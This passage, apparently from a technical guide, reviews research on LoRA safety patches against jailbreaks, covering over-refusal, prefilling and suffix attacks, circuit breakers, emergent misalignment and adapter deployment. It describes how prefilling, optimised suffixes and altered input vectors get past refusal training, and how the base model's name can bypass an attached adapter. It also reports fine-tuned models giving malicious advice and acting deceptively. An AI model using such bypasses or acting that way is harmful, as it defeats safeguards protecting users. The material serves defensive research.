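This test covers only a small part of W. A trained 4,096 by 4,096 matrix normally responds to 4,096 perpendicular input directions, which span the whole input space, so no update can be perpendicular to all of them. Low overlap with the strongest 8 shows only that the patch responds little to the inputs W amplifies most, and W still responds to the directions the patch uses.

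A similarity below 0.1 also means little without a random baseline, which Mou and colleagues don't report. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical similarity of ±1/√4,096, or about ±0.016. The largest of 64 such values would be about 0.04, and the largest across all 224 matrices in Llama 3.1 8B would be about 0.06. These figures are calculated, not measured on their adapters, but they suggest that an adapter with random directions would also score below 0.1.

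LoRA's directions may well be close to random, because A starts with random numbers. Shuttleworth and colleagues derive the first update for both methods. It responds to the direction of the training input x in full fine-tuning, and to a combination of A's random rows in LoRA. Training later turns A towards the data, but a short run at a low learning rate may leave much of the random start in place. Full fine-tuning would then overlap with W more than LoRA does on any subject, as long as typical inputs lie partly along the directions that W amplifies.

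One experiment suggests that safety is different from other subjects. Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for finance and programming on Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,000 examples each. Both overlapped more with W than the safety adapter did and damaged general ability more. Random starting values can't fully explain this because all three adapters had them. But finance and programming may have required more learning, which would have turned A further from its random start. Measuring the overlap before and throughout training would help separate these explanations.

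Other results make orthogonality look less important:

- Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared updates with the base weights in four ways and found only slightly less overlap for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. When they removed the parts of a trained update that lay along the base matrix's 64 strongest input and output directions, the model became less safe, and they had to strengthen what remained. The balance between safety and ability then improved on three tests and got slightly worse on a fourth.
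- In another control run, Gu and colleagues started the adapter on the strongest singular vectors of the base matrix, so the overlap was complete at first. With ReFAT, the model scored 81.4 on average for general ability and harmless requests, compared with 80.5 for ordinary LoRA. With CAT, it scored 76.1 compared with 56.6. If this overlap were the main cause of damage, both scores should have been lower than with ordinary LoRA.
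- Intruder dimensions cause forgetting even though they have little similarity to any original singular vector. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for them among output directions, while Mou and colleagues measured input directions, so the findings don't directly conflict. But a direction can be nearly perpendicular to the original ones and still do harm if it is strong enough.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) also disputes the broader idea that safety has its own separate directions.

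Mou and colleagues have better evidence that the patch is selective. They measured how far each kind of training moved the model's internal vectors on 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts. LoRA moved the vectors less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks than full fine-tuning did, even though it changed most weight matrices more. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, though, so the test doesn't show how the patch treats a harmless request that resembles an attack.

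### Measuring over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, a developer gives the base model and the patched model the same harmless requests and counts each model's refusals. Harmless requests that sound dangerous make the most sensitive test. XSTest is a public collection that includes such questions, for example how to kill a process on a computer. A person or another language model judges whether each response answers the question, refuses it or answers only part of it.

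Of the three studies that trained safety adapters, only the one by Gu and colleagues reports testing whether the model refuses harmless requests, using 100 requests from XSTest. With the CB patch, the model's mathematics score rose slightly, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2 to 16. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed this side effect.

Even this test may be too easy. The 150 risky-sounding requests in the training set also came from XSTest, so the model had trained on very similar questions. A hundred requests are also too few to detect small changes. A model that refuses 2% of them could have a true refusal rate of up to about 7%.

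Mou and colleagues do not report an over-refusal rate for any model, including those with LoRA patches, though they may have had the data to measure it. Their copy of WildJailbreak has 2,210 prompts, some of which are harmless. Every WildJailbreak success rate they report is a multiple of 0.05%, which is what a test on exactly 2,000 prompts would produce, so they probably scored only the harmful prompts and left out about 210 harmless ones.

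Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't run a separate test either, but they mention that their fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary programming problems. Some of the safety tax may therefore be over-refusal rather than lost reasoning ability. These problems need different solutions, because adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data could reduce refusals but wouldn't necessarily restore a lost skill.

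The developer of the reading app in the earlier example has 240 harmless test requests. Suppose the base model refuses 5 of them and the patched model refuses 15. Comparing the responses one by one might show 12 new refusals and 2 requests that only the patched model answers. If the patch had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The developer should therefore treat the increase as real and read the 12 new refusals. If most of them involve quiz sheets, for example, the training set probably needs more harmless quiz sheets.

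The developer also needs to test the patch on ordinary requests, because even a small increase in wrongful refusals can affect many people. Suppose 100 out of every 100,000 requests are attacks, and the patch cuts their success rate from 18% to 1%, which stops 17 attacks. If the patch also makes the model refuse an extra 0.5% of harmless requests, about 500 more will be wrongly refused. That might be acceptable if the attacks could help someone make a weapon, but not if they only reveal the ending of a novel.

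## Testing the patch against new attacks

A patched model that refuses 99% of test attacks may be well protected, or it may only have learned to recognise attacks like those in its training set. To tell which, a developer has to know how much the test attacks differ from the training data. Many published tests use attacks that differ only slightly, and defences usually do worse as the difference grows.

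### Four levels of novelty

An attack can be new in at least four ways. The examples here use the reading app from earlier, whose assistant must not reveal how a novel ends.

| Level | Example in the reading app | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | A quiz sheet like those in training, about a different novel | Whether the patch learned the attack or only the topics |
| New variant | A crossword grid in place of a quiz sheet | Whether it learned the method or only its usual form |
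| New strategy | Coded text, when training covered only forms and role-play | Whether the model refuses spoilers however someone asks |
| Adaptive attacker | A user who gets a refusal and keeps changing the request | Whether a determined person can still find a way through |

Researchers call an attack out-of-distribution if the training data doesn't include its kind or variant. The label covers both attacks that use a crossword grid and attacks by an adaptive attacker, so a good out-of-distribution score can mean very different things. Peng and colleagues, for example, tested their retrained input guard on new topics and new variants, but not on new strategies.

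Mou and colleagues describe their LoRA patch as a defence against unseen jailbreaks. The test prompts were unseen, but the training set covered 15 types of attack, and a further experiment suggests that the patch depended on having many of them. They split the 15 types into three groups and added one group in each round of LoRA training. The table shows the ASR on WildJailbreak after each round:

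| Attack types in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.30% | 40.05% |
| One group | 10.80% | 32.55% |
| Two groups | 5.75% | 21.70% |
| All three groups | 1.50% | 14.55% |

The first group cut the success rate by 41% on Llama but only 19% on Qwen. More than half of the total improvement on each model came from the later groups. Each round also added examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. WildJailbreak probably contains some attacks similar to the trained types, so it tests a mix of new variants and new strategies.

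Piet and colleagues ran a clearer test of new strategies, and their detector missed most of the successful attacks from two unfamiliar methods.

Testing a patch against an adaptive attacker requires attacking the patched model. Developers often replay prompts that worked on the old model. This shows whether those prompts still work, but a real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else. An automated attack that adjusts its prompts to the patched model's responses is a better test, provided the developer reruns it after every change to the patch.

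### Why refusal training can stay narrow

Models trained to refuse a request have complied with simple rewordings of it until developers added examples of those rewordings to the training data. One likely reason is that training can make a model refuse by changing very little of its behavior. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of a response.

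Suppose a model begins a harmful answer to some request half of the time and, once it has begun, finishes the answer 80% of the time, so it gives a complete harmful answer 40% of the time. Training can cut the chance of a harmful beginning to 0.1%, which reduces the chance of a complete harmful answer to 0.08% even if the 80% stays the same. The model now looks safe, but an attack that gets it past the first few words will still succeed 80% of the time.

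Qi and colleagues first showed that the opening words of a response strongly affect whether it is harmful. Before safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started every response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned during pre-training how to continue a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by making them begin with one. The safety-trained Llama 2 model began 96.1% of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

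They then compared the safety-trained and pre-trained models at each position in a set of harmful responses, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability the safety-trained model gives token v, q(v) is the probability the pre-trained model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If both models give the same probabilities, D is zero. If training raises the probability of a refusal token from 5% to 95% and only one other token is possible, D is about 2.65, while a rise from 50% to 60% gives 0.02. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the response.

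An attack called prefilling exploits this by supplying the start of the model's response. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill responses, and some online services have allowed it. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 model produced harmful output 42.1% of the time, and the rate rose to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

They trace the problem to the training examples. People who write example responses for supervised training have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

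A quick safety patch is likely to have the same weakness, especially if it is trained on stock refusals. DPO does use the harmful response, but it can make that response less likely by lowering the probability of only its first few tokens.

### Teaching the model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed training on recovery examples, in which a response starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Let x be a harmful request, h a harmful response and r a refusal. They also used ordinary instructions z, each paired with the model's original answer y, to preserve its other behaviour. The loss, averaged over the examples, is

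loss = 0.2 × [−log p(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × [−log p(y | z)]

In half of the harmful examples k is zero, which makes them ordinary refusal training. In the rest, k is a random number from 1 to 100. The model therefore learns to refuse after anything from no harmful tokens to a hundred. They used only 256 sets of harmful requests, responses and refusals to train the Llama 2 model, with these results:

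| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling with 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling with 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, same requests as above | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same requests as above | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, third set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

An optimised suffix is text that a search algorithm builds to make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. Varied sampling settings make the model choose its words more randomly, so by chance it sometimes does not refuse.

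The prefilling results are the least surprising because the training examples closely copy that attack. The repair also made the suffix and sampling attacks, which were new strategies, less successful, though nearly one suffix attack in five still worked. The side effects looked small. A judge preferred the repaired model's answers to ordinary instructions over an older model's 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before the repair. The experiment covers only one model, which is old and small by current standards.

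The repair changes the training examples rather than how the weights are updated, so a developer can try it in a LoRA patch. In the reading app, a recovery example might begin "Question 4: the murderer was" and continue with a refusal to reveal the ending. The developer would need to keep real spoilers out of the text the model learns to write. Qi and colleagues do this by computing the loss only on the refusal, not on the harmful tokens before it.

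The order of the training data may also affect how far into a response safety training has an effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measured how strongly each suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Across three models, average suppression between token positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models also resisted prefilling better.

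A model with shallow refusals may still represent that its answer is harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the model's internal vectors at those tokens. These vectors clearly separated harmful responses from harmless ones, increasingly so as the responses got longer. The vectors at ordinary response tokens were much less informative. A developer who runs the model could use this signal to stop a harmful answer, but a company that installs a patch file would also need to change the software that runs its model.

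### Circuit breakers

Training on harmful outputs instead of attacks can also protect against new strategies. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reason that a model's internal vectors during a harmful answer don't depend on which attack produced it. They therefore train a LoRA adapter on harmful answers, without needing jailbreaks, to change those vectors so that the model can't continue the answer.

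Let v be an internal vector in the base model and v′ the vector at the same place with the adapter. The training uses two losses:

rerouting loss, for harmful text = max(0, cos(v, v′))

retain loss, for harmless text = ‖v − v′‖

The first is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, with negative values set to zero. The second is the distance between them. At step t of T, the total loss is

c(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + c(t/2T) × retain loss

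where c is a constant. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both.

For example, let v be (3, 4). The adapter starts at zero, so v′ is also (3, 4), the rerouting loss is 1 and the retain loss is 0. If training turns v′ to (4, 3) on harmful text, the cosine similarity falls only to 0.96. At (4, −3) the two vectors are perpendicular and the rerouting loss is zero. Turning v′ further towards the opposite of v doesn't lower the loss further. On harmless text, the retain loss penalises any change in direction or length.

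The later layers then receive vectors that they can't use to continue the harmful answer, so the output may turn into nonsense instead of a polite refusal. A developer might accept nonsense in response to requests for weapons instructions, but not in an app where ordinary users sometimes trigger the patch by accident.

Zou and colleagues needed the base model to process harmful text without switching to a refusal, so they removed the harmful requests from many examples and kept only the responses. For Llama 3, they also added ordinary refusals to the harmless set so that the adapter wouldn't disrupt the model's existing refusals.

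The table compares the original models with their circuit-breaker versions. It also includes a Mistral model trained specifically to resist optimised suffixes.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, trained on suffixes | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Optimised suffix | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
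| Rewriting by a second model | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Altered input vectors | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

The Mistral model trained on suffixes was the best Mistral model against suffixes, but attacks rewritten by a second model still succeeded against it 59.9% of the time. The suffix-trained model had a different starting point from the other two, so the comparison is rough, but the result fits the pattern that training against one strategy gives limited protection from others. Circuit breakers did much better on average without any attacks in the training set. The prefilling results show that a LoRA adapter can change more than a response's first few tokens.

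The attacks were not completely unseen, because Zou and colleagues chose their training settings using saved attacks from the same benchmark. The patch also raised Llama's refusals of ordinary user requests from 2.2% to 6.2%, which the general ability scores didn't reflect. Its score on a conversation test barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00.

The protection also depended on which harms were in the training set. The researchers trained a separate patch on each of six categories of harm. Each patch worked best on its own category, and patches trained on broad categories transferred better than those trained on narrow ones such as cybercrime. With circuit breakers, developers therefore need to specify the harmful output instead of predicting attacks, which is easier. That suits a developer who has discovered a specific failure and knows which answers the model must never give.

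### How circuit breakers held up

Zou and colleagues' results on fixed attacks have some independent support, since circuit breakers also gave the strongest protection in Gu and colleagues' tests. The training recipe may need adjustment for other models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for 500 steps, because preliminary experiments showed that its models needed longer training than the original paper had claimed.

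Adaptive attackers did much better. Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke the method within hours of its release. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to the attack that alters input vectors and achieved a 100% success rate, compared with the 9.6% and 15.7% that Zou and colleagues had reported for their own version.

Schwinn's attack needs access to the model's weights, so a customer of an online service can't use it. Someone who has the weights and a separate adapter could just remove the adapter. Schwinn also acknowledges that this result may not carry over to realistic attacks on language models. But the finding contradicts the idea that circuit breakers remove the model's ability to produce harmful output, because the patched model could still produce it when given inputs that the original tests had missed.

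Zou and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative to circuit breakers. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal vectors and stopped the response if it detected harm at any token. They set it to refuse about as many ordinary requests as circuit breakers did. Over five tests on Llama 3 8B, the average ASR fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers didn't know about the classifier, so its result may be too optimistic. Like the signal in *Any-Depth Alignment*, the classifier works only if the operator adds it to the software that runs the model.

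### When narrow training spreads widely

Harmful training can affect a model's behavior much more broadly than intended, even though refusal training often generalizes less than developers want. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, and in a model with only 0.5 billion weights.

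This shows that a low-rank change can still have broad effects. One adapter with one input direction can affect answers on many subjects if that direction is active on all of them and later layers respond strongly to it. A safety patch could in principle affect many subjects in the same way.

A safety patch trained on a few attacks won't necessarily protect against new ones, even if fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can make a model harmful more broadly. The model may already have learned a general pattern of harmful behaviour from its pre-training text, so that a little fine-tuning is enough to bring it out. But to refuse a harmful request in an unfamiliar code, the model must first recognise what the request asks for, and a stronger tendency to refuse doesn't provide that ability. A patch that makes the model more likely to refuse in general could also make it refuse harmless requests.

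Betley and colleagues found that the insecure code had no such effect when the user requested it for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the models' broader behaviour depended on the reason the examples implied for writing it. By analogy, a refusal that explains its reason might generalise better than a stock one, but neither experiment tested this.

Tests should cover behavior well beyond the patch's subject. If some of the target responses in a refusal dataset are deceptive or give bad advice, the model could learn more than the developer intended. A test set limited to attacks and harmless prompts that resemble them would probably miss these unintended effects.

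### An automated search for fixes

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested transfer across ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and prompt injection. The Alignment Science Blog published it in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on models with 2 to 7 billion weights, and used the results to improve the next attempt. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, a realistic limit for a quick patch.

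The agents could use LoRA or other methods, such as editing a model's internal vectors directly. Chen and colleagues don't count how many of the 1,601 proposed methods used LoRA, but the best method against deception did. It trained rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices of Gemma 2 2B with 2,000 to 2,600 examples, then merged the adapters into the model. Some of the examples came in pairs, on the same principle as pairing attacks with harmless look-alikes. The examples in a pair differed only in whether a statement in the prompt was true. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it couldn't do well by contradicting everything.

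Each agent tried to raise a combined score on three to five tests. For each test, researchers calculate the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method closes. Raising a test score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half the gap. The combined score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that leaves any test unchanged gets a combined score of zero. The deception method closed 82% of the gap. Anthropic gives a range of 26% to 96% across the ten failures.

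Chen and colleagues then tested transfer in three ways:

- On a test that the agents had never seen, the top-ranked method beat the original model for all ten failures. For jailbreaks, this test used a different family of attacks.
- In conversations with an AI auditor that invented its own scenarios, the selected methods reduced almost every failure. The auditor could continue for up to five turns, so this comes closer to an adaptive attacker than a fixed set of prompts does.
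- On models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the same methods still worked. This shows that a training recipe can transfer to another model, not that one adapter file will fit both.

This is better evidence of transfer than most studies of safety patches provide, but it is limited because the unseen tests had to measure the same mechanism as the tests the agents optimised for. The jailbreak methods also combined fine-tuning with direct edits to the model's refusal direction, so their success can't be attributed to LoRA alone.

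The methods also lowered scores for following precise instructions. The scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including jailbreaks and deception. The methods still passed the check for lost ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The gains no longer transferred to other tests when the agents had only one test to improve on. In an experiment on prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test and 2.0% on a second, but widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three jailbreak tests and a separate team of agents for each. Every team improved the model's score on its own test, but the average change on the tests it hadn't seen was close to zero. Many of the apparent improvements came from the model refusing more requests, and some methods left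 it answering as few as 6% of harmless ones.

A developer who keeps adjusting a patch until it passes one attack set is fitting the patch to that set. It makes more sense to use several kinds of attack to choose between training runs, and to keep another kind for a single final test. If the developer changes the patch in response to the final test, that test is no longer independent and needs replacing.

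Even with several tests available, tuning a patch endlessly against them may not be worthwhile. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues gave the auditor four methods from different places in the ranking. On a scale where lower is safer, the original model scored 8.7, a middle-ranked method scored 2.5 and the top-ranked method scored 2.1. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the middle-ranked one, and the worst-ranked method made the model less safe than no training did. Four methods for each failure are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that spending an extra day on new kinds of attack may be more useful than making another small gain on the old ones.

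### What a low attack success rate can prove

Suppose a patched model resists all 300 attacks in a test. If the attacks are independent and each has a true success rate of p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 0.99%, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. When no attacks succeed, dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

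A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try many times. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The table shows what a perfect test result still allows:

| Attacks tested, with no successes | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
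| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

After Mou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on all three groups of attacks, 1.5% of attacks still succeeded. At that rate, an attacker has a 14% chance of at least one success in 10 independent attempts and a 78% chance in 100. The patch makes an attack take more work, but it wouldn't stop someone who can send a hundred prompts without being noticed. A developer who runs the service can also limit attempts or suspend accounts, but these controls don't apply to someone with a private copy of the model.

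Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose half of all harmful requests have a 3% success rate per attempt and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1.5%, but after 100 attempts the chance of success is 95% for the first half and zero for the second, or about 48% overall. A developer can measure this overall rate directly by trying each harmful request a fixed number of times and reporting the share that succeed at least once. Gu and colleagues did this on a small scale by sampling ten responses to every attack.

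Repetition within the test set has a similar effect. If 300 prompts are 30 variants of each of 10 reports, the test may provide little more evidence than 10 separate attacks, and no successes in 10 would still allow a true success rate as high as 26%. If the judge misses one harmful response in five, the 1% upper limit for a test of 300 rises to about 1.25%, so someone should read a sample of the responses that the judge marked as safe.

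These calculations apply only to attacks of the kind tested. They give no limit for a new strategy or for an attacker who studies the patched model for gaps. To test for those, the developer can give skilled testers the patched model, a fixed amount of time and freedom to change their approach, then record how many attempts each success took. If the testers find nothing in two days, the result is evidence about two days of effort by those testers, and the developer should describe it that way in the release notes.

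## Releasing, combining and withdrawing patches

Once a patch passes its tests, the developer can either merge it into the model's weights or keep it in a separate file that the software applies alongside the weights. This choice affects how fast the model runs and how easily the developer can withdraw the patch.

### Merging and attaching

To merge a patch, the developer computes W + (α/r)BA once for each adapted matrix and saves the result in place of W. The merged matrix has the same shape as W, so the model does no more work per token than before. Hu and colleagues could therefore claim that LoRA adds no delay. With an attached patch, the model must also compute (α/r)B(Ax) for every token.

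A merged model is a new full copy. Arif and colleagues estimate that downloading a model with 7 billion weights takes about 19 minutes at 100 megabits per second. An 80 MB adapter would take about 6 seconds at the same speed. The developer doesn't have to distribute the merged copy, because a customer who already has the base model can download the adapter and merge it locally. This keeps the download small and still lets the model run at full speed.

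Merging can lose part of a patch to rounding. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so if a patch changes a weight by less than half that amount, the merged weight rounds back to its old value. The spacing is finer for weights closer to zero, so some of the patch survives, and the loss may be negligible. Still, a short run at a low learning rate produces small changes, so the developer should test the merged model as well as the attached adapter.

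Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA from a merged matrix recovers W, and that a different adapter can then be added. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, rounding can make the recovered weights differ slightly from the originals, so keeping a copy of the original file is safer.

### Serving many adapters at once

Keeping adapters attached helps most when one server runs many versions of the same model. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the weights from memory. Servers therefore process requests in batches, so one read of the weights serves many users.

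In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) measured how much time batching requests saves. When they increased the batch from 1 request to 32, the time per token rose from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts and from 17 to 34 for longer ones. Thirty-two users could each get their next token in at most twice the time one user would wait.

Requests for different merged adapters can't share the computation of Wx, because each merged version has its own W. With attached adapters, the server computes Wx for the whole batch together, then adds each request's own small correction. Punica does this with a custom GPU routine that groups requests by adapter. When serving many adapters on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights, it processed 12 times as many tokens per second as existing systems and added about 2 milliseconds per token.

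Loading a new adapter onto the GPU added about 2 milliseconds, compared with about 30 to generate a token. The GPU can keep processing other requests while it copies the adapter, and the new request joins the batch at the next token.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) saves GPU memory by keeping all the adapters in the server's main memory and copying to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. GPU memory also has to hold the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in each conversation. Adapters and caches of different sizes are constantly loaded and removed, which can leave gaps in memory that are too small to use.

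S-LoRA avoids the gaps by dividing the memory into equal-sized pages, each holding one vector as wide as the model's internal vectors. A stored text of 500 tokens needs 500 pages for each cache matrix, and a rank-16 adapter matrix needs 16, so either can use pages the other has freed. Sheng and colleagues served thousands of adapters from one GPU, with up to 4 times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source server.

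That comparison used a simple way of running LoRA on the 2023 version of vLLM. According to vLLM's *Using LoRA adapters*, the software now processes requests for the base model and for different adapters in parallel. A developer can therefore attach a patch without building a special server, but shouldn't expect the speedups measured in 2023 to hold against current software.

If every user gets the same safety patch, these systems offer little benefit. All requests then use the same weights, so the developer can merge the patch and batch requests as before. Keeping the patch separate is more useful while only some users have it, or when customers have their own adapters.

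An attached patch also has to be hard to bypass. In vLLM, a client selects an adapter by putting its name in the request's model field. If the server still accepts the base model's name, anyone who can send requests directly to the server can use the unpatched model. The developer should block that name or have the server select the adapter.

### Learned prefixes and the 24% delay

The learned prefix that Arif and colleagues proposed is a smaller kind of patch, with 50 vectors. On Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800 in total.

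The prefix was trained in two stages, supervised training followed by DPO. DPO alone reduced toxic language but made the text much less fluent, while supervised training alone kept it fluent but barely reduced toxicity.

The LoRA adapters used for comparison were trained on the same data in the same two stages. The model generated 25 responses to each prompt, and a classifier scored each response for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

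| Patch | Trained numbers | Toxicity score | Reduction | Added inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 0.24 | 69.23% | 2.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 0.24 | 69.23% | 22.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 0.21 | 73.08% | 24% |

LoRA also did better than the prefix when Arif and colleagues used only 20% or 50% of the training data, so its advantage at these settings is probably real. But that advantage is small compared with the effect of changing the prefix's settings. Doubling the prefix to 100 vectors lowered the toxicity score to about 0.14, and raising DPO's constant β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered it to about 0.12, with some loss of fluency. Tuning might improve the LoRA patch too. The table is therefore weak evidence that LoRA is more effective, though it shows that a tiny prefix can work nearly as well.

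Arif and colleagues probably timed an attached adapter, which would explain why they found a 24% delay despite LoRA's claim of no added delay. A merged adapter would have added none at any rank.

The rank-16 adapter has 0.59% as many weights as the model and adds roughly that share of multiplications. The rank-1 adapter adds only 0.04%, yet its delay was just 1.5 percentage points lower. This suggests that most of the delay comes from costs that hardly depend on rank, such as starting many small GPU operations and moving vectors in and out of memory. Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of cost in LoRA training.

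Better software can reduce this delay. Punica's 2 milliseconds are about 7% of a 30-millisecond step, though the comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues used different hardware and models. The 24% figure describes one implementation and doesn't apply if the developer merges the patch.

A prefix needs no extra operations inside the layers, because the model processes it like 50 more tokens of input, but it takes up 50 positions in the context window. The prefix file is 4.71 MB, so at 100 megabits per second it transfers only about six seconds faster than an 80 MB adapter. Speed is a good reason to choose a prefix only if the patch must stay separate from the weights.

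### Why patches interfere

A developer who releases a patch every month will soon have several, and the obvious way to combine them is to add them all to the base weights:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

A server that accepts only one adapter per request can still compute the sum of two patches, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, where each B includes its scaling factor. Stacking A₁ on top of A₂ and placing B₁ beside B₂ gives a single adapter whose product is exactly this sum, so two rank-16 patches become one rank-32 patch.

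The sum is exact, but the patched model may behave badly because each patch was trained without the other. If the rows of A₁ and A₂ point in similar directions, both patches respond to the same inputs. Their corrections may then partly cancel, or add up to one that is too strong, which could cause over-refusal.

In the earlier rank-1 example, the patch had the row (1, 1, 0) and the column (2, 0, −1), and it added (8, 0, −4) to the output for the input (3, 1, 5). Suppose a second patch has the same row but the column (−1, 0, 0.5). It adds (−4, 0, 2) for that input, so only half of the original correction remains when both patches are applied.

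Even patches with perpendicular rows can interfere, because one patch's corrections in early layers give the other patch later-layer inputs that it was not trained on.

Averaging the patches causes further problems. If the developer averages the two A matrices and the two B matrices separately, the product is

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each patch now has a quarter of its original strength, and the last two terms combine one patch's input directions with the other's output directions. Neither training run produced those combinations, so their effects are unpredictable.

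Arif and colleagues tested several ways of combining prefixes that reduced toxic language and gender bias in Llama 2 7B. In the table, the toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic response out of 25, and gendered language is the share of sentences containing words such as "he" or "she". Replay means mixing toxicity examples into the later training on bias.

| Patch | Toxic rate | Gendered language |
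|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity prefix only | 43% | 70% |
| Average of the two prefixes | 100% | 60% |
| Bias prefix trained on top of the frozen toxicity prefix, with replay | 83% | 15% |
| One prefix trained on toxicity, then bias, with replay | 58% | 3% |
| One prefix trained on toxicity, then bias, without replay | 58% | 9% |

Averaging the two prefixes removed all the protection against toxic responses. Concatenating them removed most of it, even though the bias prefix had been trained with the other one in place. The second result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that simple concatenation can combine specialised patches.

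Training a single prefix on one problem and then the other worked best. Arif and colleagues credit replay with limiting the damage, but the toxic rate was 58% with or without it. Replay did make the responses to the toxicity prompts more fluent and further reduced gendered language.

The bias prefix on its own produced no toxic responses, but its text was highly repetitive, so Arif and colleagues don't count this as an improvement. A developer who measured only toxicity could easily have mistaken the result for an improvement.

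These results come from one model, and from prefixes rather than LoRA adapters. They still show that patches that work separately can fail together, so a developer needs to test the exact combination that users will run.

### Successive rounds of LoRA training

Mou and colleagues ran the closest test of monthly LoRA patches, a three-round experiment in which each round added new types of jailbreak. The attack success rate fell with every round, but it stayed higher than when they trained on all the data at once.

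The table gives the ASR on WildJailbreak after the third round and after a single run, and includes the full fine-tuning baseline.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: three rounds | One run | Llama 3.1 8B: three rounds | One run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, supervised | 14.55% | 7.80% | 1.50% | 0.45% |
| Full fine-tuning, DPO | 21.35% | 15.95% | 8.65% | 6.45% |

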